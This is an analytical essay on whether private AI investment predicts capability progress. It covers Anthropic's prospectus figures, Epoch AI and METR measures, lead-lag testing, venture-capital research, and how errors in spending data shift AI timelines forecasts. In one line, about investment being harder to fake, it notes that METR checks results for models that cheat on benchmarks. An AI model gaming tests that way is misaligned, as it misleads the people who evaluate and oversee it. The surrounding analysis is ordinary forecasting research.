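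OpenAI has many more users to serve. Stanford HAI's chart of Epoch AI's estimates divides OpenAI's 2025 compute spending into $8.3 billion for research and training and $8.0 billion for serving users. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes, put its total costs for the year at $34 billion. On these figures, about a quarter of OpenAI's costs went on computing for research and training. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, which is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's compute total of $16.3 billion. However, the payments to Microsoft probably also include its contractual share of OpenAI's revenue.

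Little of the research money pays for the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller experiments, generating synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. All of this spending can advance AI, but a forecaster who assumes that a whole funding round will go to the next model's final training run will greatly overestimate the model's size.

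The $5 billion estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI spread over several years. The chart in the AI Index adds the $3 billion and the $1 billion to get $4 billion for research and training. The $5 billion estimate is presumably higher because it allows for the full cost of the research compute.

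### Anthropic's accounts as a test of the estimates

Until October 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's finances only from leaks and the company's own announcements. That information can now be checked against the S-1 and the amended version that followed on November 2. US rules require auditors to check the annual figures in such a filing, but the 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The 2025 figures in the table come from Reuters' reports on the draft. The earlier figures for 2026 come from *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of press reports by Augment, a firm that trades in shares of private companies, and from an investor presentation that Parekh describes.

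| Figure | Earlier estimate or report | Prospectus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | +2% |
| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | +8% |
| Total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | +30% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | −1% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion (projected) | $11.56 billion | +6% |
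| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $0.56 billion (projected) | $0.97 billion | +74% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | +1% |

The estimates of revenue and compute were good, but Epoch AI's estimate of total expenses was $3 billion too low. Compute explains only about $0.5 billion of that gap. Epoch AI had calculated expenses by adding Anthropic's revenue to its projected loss, but that loss excluded costs such as depreciation, and possibly also stock-based pay. Profits are also hard to predict because they are a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes them greatly.

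Anthropic's compute figure is also more useful to a forecaster than its total expenses. Its expenses for the third quarter of 2026 include $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, which are unrelated to building models.

This test covers only one company, and most of the earlier figures seem to have come from Anthropic itself, so it shows that the leaks were accurate, not that outsiders can estimate a secretive developer's spending from scratch. Still, the 8% error is much smaller than the largest first revisions to the AI Index, which have reached 34%, and the test concerns money that Anthropic actually spent on compute.

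Funding rounds would have suggested much higher spending. Anthropic's financing in the first half of 2026 was $110.8 billion, more than twelve times its compute bill of $8.9 billion. According to Downing, less than a third of that bill was for serving customers. If the rest was all for research and training, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on them. It could have paid for this with money from customers, since revenue was $16.3 billion and its operations brought in more cash than they used.

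At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93% of everything it had ever raised. It has spent a lot, but its customers have paid for most of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts this less precisely, concluding that the company "has spent very little money". Tully gives a lower cash figure, $122 billion, but $131.7 billion fits the other accounts better. Anthropic started the year with $20.3 billion, and adding its financing and the cash from its operations, minus capital expenditure, gives about $134 billion.

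Investors' money now mainly backs future spending. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take more than 22 years to spend the full amount. The company clearly expects to grow, but it doesn't have to spend the whole sum. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, and about 70% of that value is non-cancellable. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total $45 billion, of which Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion.

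## Has investment predicted AI progress?

Private investment in AI fell in 2022 and 2023, the years when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to the 2026 edition of the AI Index, it fell by 28% from 2021 to 2023 and then more than tripled by 2025. A forecast of slower progress based on the decline would have been badly wrong about 2023.

Despite one bad year, investment could still predict the pace of progress on average, perhaps after a delay. Checking this requires a measure of capability for the same years.

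### Investment and capability side by side

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

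where *t* is the time a task takes a person and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and got the same result for the whole period, but found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The increase from 89 to 110 days doesn't show a slowdown, because the two estimates use different tasks.

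Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers more than software. The table shows the best score at the end of each year alongside private investment. The 2022 score is for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT.

| Year | Private AI investment | Change | Best ECI score at year's end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
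| 2022 | $113.0 billion | −22.3% | 113.0 (GPT-3.5) | – |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | −7.7% | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 13.2 |
| 2024 | $151.5 billion | +45.2% | 142.7 (o1) | 16.5 |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | +127.5% | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 12.4 |
| 2026, to June | – | – | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 7.4 (15 a year) |

Investment growth ranged from −22% to +128%, while capability gained between 12 and 17 points a year throughout. Suppose that capability improves steadily by *g* points a year and that each doubling of investment adds a fixed bonus *k* years later:

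Δ*C*ₜ = *g* + *b* × Δln *I*ₜ₋ₖ.

If *b* is positive, years of fast investment growth should precede years of large gains. The correlation between the two columns is 0.00 with a one-year delay and −0.36, the opposite of the expected sign, with a two-year delay. Four observations are too few to rule out a real effect, and the scores are uncertain (Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130). But the table doesn't support the idea that total investment predicts the pace of AI progress.

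Investment data match the trend in time horizons somewhat better. On METR's newer task set, the longest time horizon of any model rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024, or half a doubling in 14 months. It then doubled about three and a half times in nine months, reaching an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Progress was slow during and just after two years of falling investment, and sped up as investment recovered.

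One reason not to read much into this is that some of the jump may come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a small improvement can move a model across that range, which the 2024 models crossed.

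Second, a new training method explains the acceleration more easily than a general increase in funding does, although developers still needed money to apply the method at scale. The method produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of four capability measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best, and the reasoning models' trend was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Developers had not been training their models for that setting.

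The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January set had times measured on real people.

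A forecaster also has to decide which kind of progress to predict from investment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons implied by benchmark scores with those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. If work inside companies is the better measure, the record investment of 2025 has so far produced less progress than METR's chart suggests.

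### Generative AI funding alone

The AI Index total includes carmakers, drug companies and payment firms, so a fairer test might use only the companies that build systems like ChatGPT. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 amount, although the overall total fell.

Generative AI funding fits the capability record much better. It rose almost ninefold in 2023, by about 19% in 2024 according to the 2025 edition, and by more than 200% in 2025. The ECI gains one year later were 16.5 points, 12.4 points and a rate of 15 points a year, so larger funding increases were followed by larger gains. However, with only three pairs of numbers, the rankings would match by chance one time in six, and the differences between the gains are smaller than the uncertainty in some of the scores.

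The bigger problem is that nobody could have used the generative AI investment series at the time, because Stanford HAI first included it in the 2024 edition of its AI Index, more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Its staff added the category because generative AI had already succeeded.

Quid put OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI infrastructure/research/governance", a category that few people would have picked in advance as the source of the next breakthrough. A forecaster in 2021 who wanted to follow language models would more likely have picked Quid's existing category for natural language processing and customer support, where investment peaked that year and then declined.

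Even a forecaster who knew to watch generative AI would have had little warning from the investment data. Generative AI companies raised only about $3 billion in 2022, or 3% of the AI total in that edition. The large deals came after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI eight weeks after the release, in January 2023. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June, and by the end of October Amazon and Google had agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic. These deals total up to $17.3 billion, about two thirds of the year's generative AI funding if Quid counted them in full.

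OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before any of this money arrived. It relied on earlier funding, including Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021, which is consistent with the argument that money pays for compute and more compute makes models more capable. But Microsoft's initial $1 billion would have been under 2% of the AI Index total for 2019, and nothing in the total showed that it mattered more than the money going to self-driving cars. Some people bet on large language models early because they expected larger models to work better, and they used that belief to decide which deals to watch.

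### Why the totals can't settle the question

The AI Index series begins in 2013, so it has 13 yearly figures and 12 yearly changes. Comparing each change with progress a year later leaves at most 11 pairs, and in a sample that small, even a series unrelated to progress will often show a sizable correlation. With 11 pairs, a correlation has to exceed 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. If investment's true correlation with later progress were 0.3, which would still be useful to a forecaster, detecting it four times out of five would require about 85 observations. Collecting that many quarterly observations would take 21 years, and the quarterly totals depend mostly on a few giant funding rounds.

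Researchers can also test several combinations of investment series and delay until one appears to predict progress. Three series (all private investment, corporate investment and generative AI investment) and three possible delays make nine tests. If no series had predictive value and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one result that was significant at the 5% level.

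Comparing levels instead of changes makes the problem worse. For 2022–2025, the best ECI score has a correlation of 0.84 with private investment in dollars, but its correlation with the calendar year is above 0.99. Any two series that both rise will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold demonstrated this in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974) by generating pairs of unrelated series in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. A standard test showed a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs.

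Investment also rises after breakthroughs, as it did after ChatGPT, and yearly totals can hide which came first. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a smaller one in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Investment rose by 45% that year, so an annual chart shows investment and progress accelerating together. But several of the year's largest funding rounds, including OpenAI's in October and Databricks' in December, came after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. A third factor can also affect investment, progress or both. Rising interest rates in 2022, for example, reduced funding for start-ups of every kind but had no effect on a model that OpenAI was already training.

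### What a proper test would look like

A lead-lag test asks whether past investment improves a forecast of capability that already uses past capability. The analyst would:

1. Choose the investment series, the capability measure and the delay before looking at the results.
2. Use the edition of the investment data available on each forecast date.
3. Forecast capability from its own past, then add investment and see whether the errors shrink on data the model hasn't seen.
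4. Run the same test in reverse, to see whether capability predicts investment better than investment predicts capability.

Epoch AI's study of acceleration already carries out much of the third step. It fits eight curves to the data up to a given date, measures each curve's prediction error over the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats. The only inputs are the date and whether a model is a reasoning model. Adding lagged investment as an input would be a modest extension, and it would show whether investment data make the forecasts more accurate than extending the trend alone.

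Comparing individual developers could provide more observations, since each has its own funding dates and model scores. Comparing countries is rougher. Private investors put 23 times as much money into US AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on the ECI, a level US models had first passed in March. This puts the US lead at about four months. The comparison may understate the link between investment and capability because it ignores Chinese state money and the fact that followers can copy leaders, but it suggests that private investment totals are a poor guide to relative capability.

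Economists have run lead-lag tests of this kind outside AI. In *Venture Capital and Innovation: Which Is First?* (2011), Masayuki Hirukawa and Masako Ueda used data on US manufacturing industries to test whether venture investment came before or after innovation. They found that productivity growth often preceded higher venture investment, and that higher venture investment was often followed a year later by lower productivity growth and fewer patents. A year may be too short for a start-up's invention to affect a whole industry, but the results fit the view that investors respond to new technology at least as much as they create it.

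### What finance research says about venture money and innovation

The best evidence that venture capital causes innovation comes from a 1979 change in US pension rules. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner's *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000) examines patents in 20 US manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. A simple correlation between funding and patents would exaggerate the effect of funding, because a promising new technology both attracts investors and produces patents. But when the Labor Department clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital, venture funding rose for reasons unrelated to technology. Industries that already relied on venture capital were the most exposed to the change.

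Kortum and Lerner estimated that venture capital accounted for about 8% of industrial innovations in 1983–1992, although it equaled less than 3% of corporate research spending. They also found that, among 530 companies in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, other inventors cited the patents of venture-backed companies more often, so those companies weren't just filing a larger number of trivial patents.

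The finding that money can cause innovation probably applies to AI too, but the estimated size of the effect probably doesn't. In the period studied, venture capital was a small addition to research budgets and went to young companies that could do a lot with a few million dollars. The last billion in a $122 billion round is unlikely to be as productive per dollar. AI has also had no equivalent of the 1979 rule change, which helped researchers separate the effect of money from the effect of technical promise.

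*Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), by Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner, covers more than 4,000 venture investments from 1987 to 1995. When the money flowing into venture funds doubled, valuations of otherwise similar companies rose by between 7% and 21% because investors were competing for a limited number of attractive deals. The higher valuations were unrelated to how well the companies later did.

This result weakens the argument that investors' prices reveal inside knowledge about AI. It matters less for the argument that money pays for progress, because a company that raises the same cash at a higher share price just gives up a smaller stake. That cash would buy less progress if the inflow also raised researchers' pay or chip prices, but Gompers and Lerner didn't study this. Money also flows into AI partly because a few companies have succeeded, so the study's estimate doesn't show how much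 of a valuation like Anthropic's is due to excess money.

*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed US start-ups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in hot markets, when investors were backing many companies, were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents and more citations per patent than companies that went public after being funded in quieter times. The pattern also held among companies backed by the most experienced investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that abundant money lets investors try more unusual ideas.

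For AI, this suggests that a boom widens the range of outcomes. Because the most capable model depends on the best company rather than the average one, a boom could speed up progress at the frontier even if most of the money is wasted. But the effect would take years to appear and would come from new companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic received most of their money long after their first rounds. A total made up mostly of their later rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many unusual ideas investors are funding.

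All three studies used the older venture databases that later audits found to be incomplete. Random errors in investment data usually make the estimated effect of investment smaller than the true effect, so better data might have shown a stronger link between money and patents. Leaving out failed companies would bias the results in other ways.

### The case for using investment data anyway

Investment data is quick and frequent. A company often announces a round on the day it signs, and CB Insights publishes totals every quarter. But tests of released models are also quick. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. METR skips some models. Its May 2026 update had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all released in April. Even so, a forecaster would have waited longer for the AI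 Index's yearly investment total. Investment data has an advantage for companies that haven't released anything, because they have no model to test.

Investment is also harder to fake than a benchmark score. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a popular test, and METR has to check its results for models that cheat, but a company can't claim for long to have $30 billion that it doesn't have. This argument is strong for cash from independent investors but much weaker for conditional promises, cloud credits and money from suppliers who expect to get it back as sales. Investment data can also contain data-entry errors, like the one for Uali.

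Investors as a group did not foresee the rise of generative AI. In 2022, they put about 97% of their AI money into companies outside it. This weakens the most important claim for using investment data in forecasts, which is that investors pay today for what they expect a company to achieve. Large funding rounds are still useful because they show which developers will be able to afford more computing power over the next year or two. But they show this for only a handful of companies, and a total that includes thousands of others obscures it.

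### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI models help improve AI, a developer might progress faster without raising more money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence it found most informative.

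nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that is still active, offered a different explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have been much help. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

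Increased spending on compute is a third possible explanation. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending rose about sixfold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The three explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI is doing more of the research, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve. If reasoning training started late, there should be a single jump followed by a steady trend. If compute is responsible, progress should slow when spending stops growing so fast. There are still too few Anthropic models from after the change to tell which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

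Research by AI could weaken the link between money and progress, since an AI agent may do work that would otherwise require an expensive researcher. In the equation above, *g* would rise, and a forecaster who credited the faster progress to investment would overestimate *b*. But agents run on compute, and they can propose more experiments than a company can afford to run. If experiments become the bottleneck, progress may depend on money even more than before. Agents are also limited in what they can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

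The relationship between investment and progress is likely to change, so the results of even a well-run test on data from 2013 to 2025 might not hold for 2027. Faster research would also shorten the time between a breakthrough and the revenue and funding that follow it, making it even harder to tell from yearly totals whether the money or the progress came first.

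## How much do errors in investment data change AI forecasts?

Investment totals have been poor predictors on their own, but many AI forecasts combine a dollar figure with other inputs. The best-known forecasts use what developers spend on computing, not what investors put into AI companies, so errors in venture databases have almost no direct effect on them. The errors do affect similar forecasts built from venture totals. A total that is wrong by a constant factor usually moves the forecast date by months, but a wrong growth rate can move it by years.

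### What forecasters use as the spending input

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, was the starting point for much later work. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a forecasting tournament, Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, then estimated when a developer could obtain that much, given trends in chip prices, algorithms and willingness to spend.

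Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until 2040. Spending would eventually reach a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. Cotra arrived at these assumptions by reasoning about what a company would pay for a transformative model and how much of the budget would go to the final training run, not from venture totals. The median forecast for a transformative model was 2050. Epoch AI considers the required compute much harder to estimate than the three trends. Cotra used six hypotheses for it, based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

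Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also relies on an assumption about the largest training run, in this case the purchase price of its chips, servers and networking. The median scenario extends a trend of about threefold growth a year to $200 billion in 2030, and the other two reach $30 billion and $1 trillion. Epoch AI first used about $300 billion for the median but lowered it because the projected training runs would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity. That 1.5-fold correction is about as large as the biggest revisions in the AI Index.

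Epoch AI found that the spending assumption significantly affected the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the total number of models and the way compute is spread among them had larger effects. The number of models close in size to the largest run matters a great deal at first, but much less by 2030, when the leading models will be far above 10²⁶ operations. Spending probably matters more at higher thresholds. The first model above 10²⁸ operations appears in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario, although the scenarios differ in how many models developers train as well as in spending.

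Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a world economy in which AI gradually automates human work. Major AI firms spent about $50 billion a quarter in 2024, so Epoch AI "loosely" assumes a starting point of $200 billion for the year, with a fourfold margin in either direction. The model then calculates later investment by finding the path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time. Epoch AI reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world GDP in this model, about 50 times its level when the model came out.

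The AI Index's private investment total for 2024 is about $150 billion. A forecaster could have used it in GATE and stayed well within the fourfold margin, but only by luck, because it doesn't measure the same thing as GATE's investment input. Other inputs are far less certain. Epoch AI puts the compute needed to automate all work between 10³³ and 10⁴¹ operations. If compute grew fivefold a year and nothing else improved, making up for a fourfold error in spending would take about ten months, while going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than 11 years. Epoch AI warns that GATE's numerical predictions are "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than its general conclusions.

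The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its forecast on chips instead of dollars. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* multiplies yearly growth in the world's stock of AI computing power (2.25-fold) by yearly growth in the leading company's share of it (1.5-fold). That gives the leading company about 3.4 times as much compute each year as the year before.

The AI Futures Project's later model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts for changes in compute, staff and the automation of research. It moved the median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a leading developer's whole programming staff, from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower expected growth in compute and staff accounts for only about one of those five years. About two come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research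 before a superhuman coder exists, and the other two from updated parameters and from including the compute that experiments need.

The same post gives an example of how outdated inputs can affect a forecast. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a successor to Cotra's, originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and using newer data on them moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

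### How a wrong level moves the date

Suppose a developer spends *S* on its largest training run this year, spending grows by a factor of *g* every year, and a milestone requires spending of *S*\*. The milestone is then

*t* = ln(*S*\*/*S*) / ln *g*

years away. If the recorded value of *S* is too low by a factor of *k*, the forecast date is too late by

ln *k* / ln *g*

years, however distant the milestone is. If the recorded value is too high, the forecast date is too early by the same amount.

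A realistic value for *k* is 1.55, the factor by which later editions of the AI Index raised the figure for 2021. The value of *g* has changed. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Faster growth makes an error in the level less important, because spending makes up the difference sooner.

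| Growth in spending | Where the rate comes from | Shift if the level is wrong by a factor of 1.55 | Time for an 80-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 4 months | 3.5 years |
| 2.4-fold a year | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 2.0-fold a year | Low end of Cottier and colleagues' range | 8 months | 6.3 years |
| Doubling every two years | Cotra, 2020 | 1.3 years | 12.6 years |
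| 1.2-fold a year | Epoch AI's median scenario after 2030 | 2.4 years | 24 years |

Errors in the level of spending become serious when growth slows. In Cotra's model, once spending reaches its ceiling, it grows only as fast as GDP. At 3% a year, it would take almost 15 years to make up for a ceiling that was wrong by a factor of 1.55, if nothing else improved.

In practice, chips and algorithms improve, so spending errors shift most forecasts by less than the table shows. If a milestone depends on training compute, *g* should be the growth rate of training compute, which Epoch AI now estimates at fivefold a year. A 1.55-fold error in spending then moves the date by just over three months. If algorithms also become 3.5 times as efficient each year, which is one recent estimate, the shift is less than two months.

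### Why errors in growth do more damage

An error in the growth rate compounds every year. Suppose a milestone requires an 80-fold rise in spending, from $2.5 billion to $200 billion. This takes 5 years if spending grows 2.4-fold a year and 6.3 years if it grows 2.0-fold. Replacing the 2024 growth estimate of 2.4-fold with the current 3.5-fold brings the date forward by 18 months, more than four times the effect of a 55% error in the level of spending.

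Anthropic's compute spending has already grown more than 80-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. An 80-fold rise takes 3.2 years at Anthropic's rate and 4.0 years at OpenAI's, so the choice of company changes the forecast by about ten months.

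The growth rate of training costs is uncertain too. Cottier and colleagues' range of 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold a year puts an 80-fold rise between 4.1 and 6.3 years away. Their estimate depends heavily on how they value TPUs, Google's own AI chips, whose costs are harder to estimate than those of chips on public sale. When they left out models trained on TPUs, annual growth rose from 2.4-fold to 2.9-fold, which brings the 80-fold rise forward by almost 11 months. Epoch AI's dashboard gives no margin of error for its newer estimate of 3.5-fold a year.

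Revenue forecasts have the same weakness. As a cross-check on its own model, the AI Futures Project extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was roughly $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If revenue had actually been 55% higher, that date would come less than four months earlier, but if revenue grew threefold a year, it would come 1.7 years later.

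Errors in a database can turn into growth errors when they affect one end of a series more than the other. If the first figure in a series covering *T* years is too low by a factor of *k*, then ln *g* is too high by ln *k* / *T*. Take private AI investment from 2021 to 2025:

| Figures used | Growth a year | Time for an 80-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 from the 2022 edition, 2025 from the 2026 edition | 39% | 13 years |
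| Both from the 2026 edition | 24% | 20 years |
| Both from the 2026 edition, starting in 2023 | 82% | 7 years |

Mixing editions shortens the forecast by seven years. Starting in 2023, when investment was at its lowest since 2020, shortens it by 13 years. But all three forecasts are far from the 3.5 years implied by the growth of training costs, because total private investment includes money for thousands of companies that don't train leading models. Using private investment as a stand-in for training spending causes a larger error than any revision would.

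Growth is also unlikely to stay constant. Epoch AI argues that investors would rather increase spending about tenfold at a time and check the results than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. Larger projects take longer to build, so each step should take longer than the last. If this is right, a forecast that applies today's growth rate for a decade will give dates that are too early, even if its data are perfect.

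### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast that depends only on growth rates. They reason as follows:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute.
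3. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. If time horizon is a power function of compute and algorithmic efficiency combined, which fits this pattern, its growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

This gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving compute growth doubles the time it takes for horizons to double. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past spending on research and training compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own projections, which the news site The Information reported. Growth slows from about 2028 in these projections, which delays a time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033. For models that succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven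 years.

If every spending figure is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out of this rule. If the 2018 figure alone were too low by a factor of 1.55, the forecast growth of time horizons would fall by only about 5%, because the error would be spread over seven years of data. OpenAI's projections matter much more. A company's plan for spending in 2029 may be a sales pitch or a bad guess, and auditors can't check it in advance.

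Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute at roughly the same rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Including this flattening in the forecast increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so the shape of the curve can matter more than any likely error in the spending data. Adding researchers to the model made little difference, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

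The larger problem is that time horizons have been growing faster since the paper came out. METR's latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that Whitfill and colleagues used. If the rule held, the logarithmic growth rate of compute should also have roughly doubled, but Epoch AI's estimate for training compute has barely changed, from 4.6-fold a year in May 2025 to fivefold in November 2026. METR's newer estimate uses different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. At the newer pace, public models would reach a one-month horizon before the end of 2027.

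Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not research labor, limits how fast algorithms improve. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If AI is already doing a growing share of the research, a slowdown in spending may delay progress less than they expect.

### From dollars to compute

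A forecaster who starts with investment data must first estimate how much of the money pays for training. Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 is about 1/300 of the AI Index's private investment total. That ratio is unlikely to stay the same from year to year. If a company's compute spending grows 3.5-fold a year but the share used for final training runs halves over four years, spending on those runs grows only 2.9-fold a year. An 80-fold rise in that spending then takes about seven months longer than it would if the share stayed constant.

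Estimates of what a training run costs depend on whether they count the full price of the chips or only the value the chips lose during the run. Suppose a company buys a cluster of chips for $1 billion and trains a model on it for 100 days. Epoch AI's 2025 projections would count the full $1 billion as the investment in that run. But the company still owns the cluster afterwards. At the 36% annual depreciation rate Epoch AI uses, the cluster loses only about $115 million of its value during the run. Cottier and colleagues count only this loss, plus energy, so the two methods can give costs that differ almost ninefold. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, confusing the two measures shifts a forecast by about 1.7 years.

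Using cloud rental prices gives a third figure, which includes the cloud company's profit. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.5-fold a year at rental prices and 2.4-fold by their main method, so the choice of method hardly affects the trend as long as a forecaster uses the same one throughout.

Funding rounds also leave out debt. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion in debt behind Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure.

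The next step is to work out how much computing the chips do. Epoch AI's projections start from Nvidia's H100 chip and give ranges for its price and speed. Applied to the $1 billion cluster, they produce the following:

| Step | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip, including servers and networking | $48,000 | $24,000 | 2 |
| Top speed, in trillions of operations a second | 990 | 1,979 | 2 |
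| Share of the top speed achieved in training | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Training compute from 100 days | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 12 |

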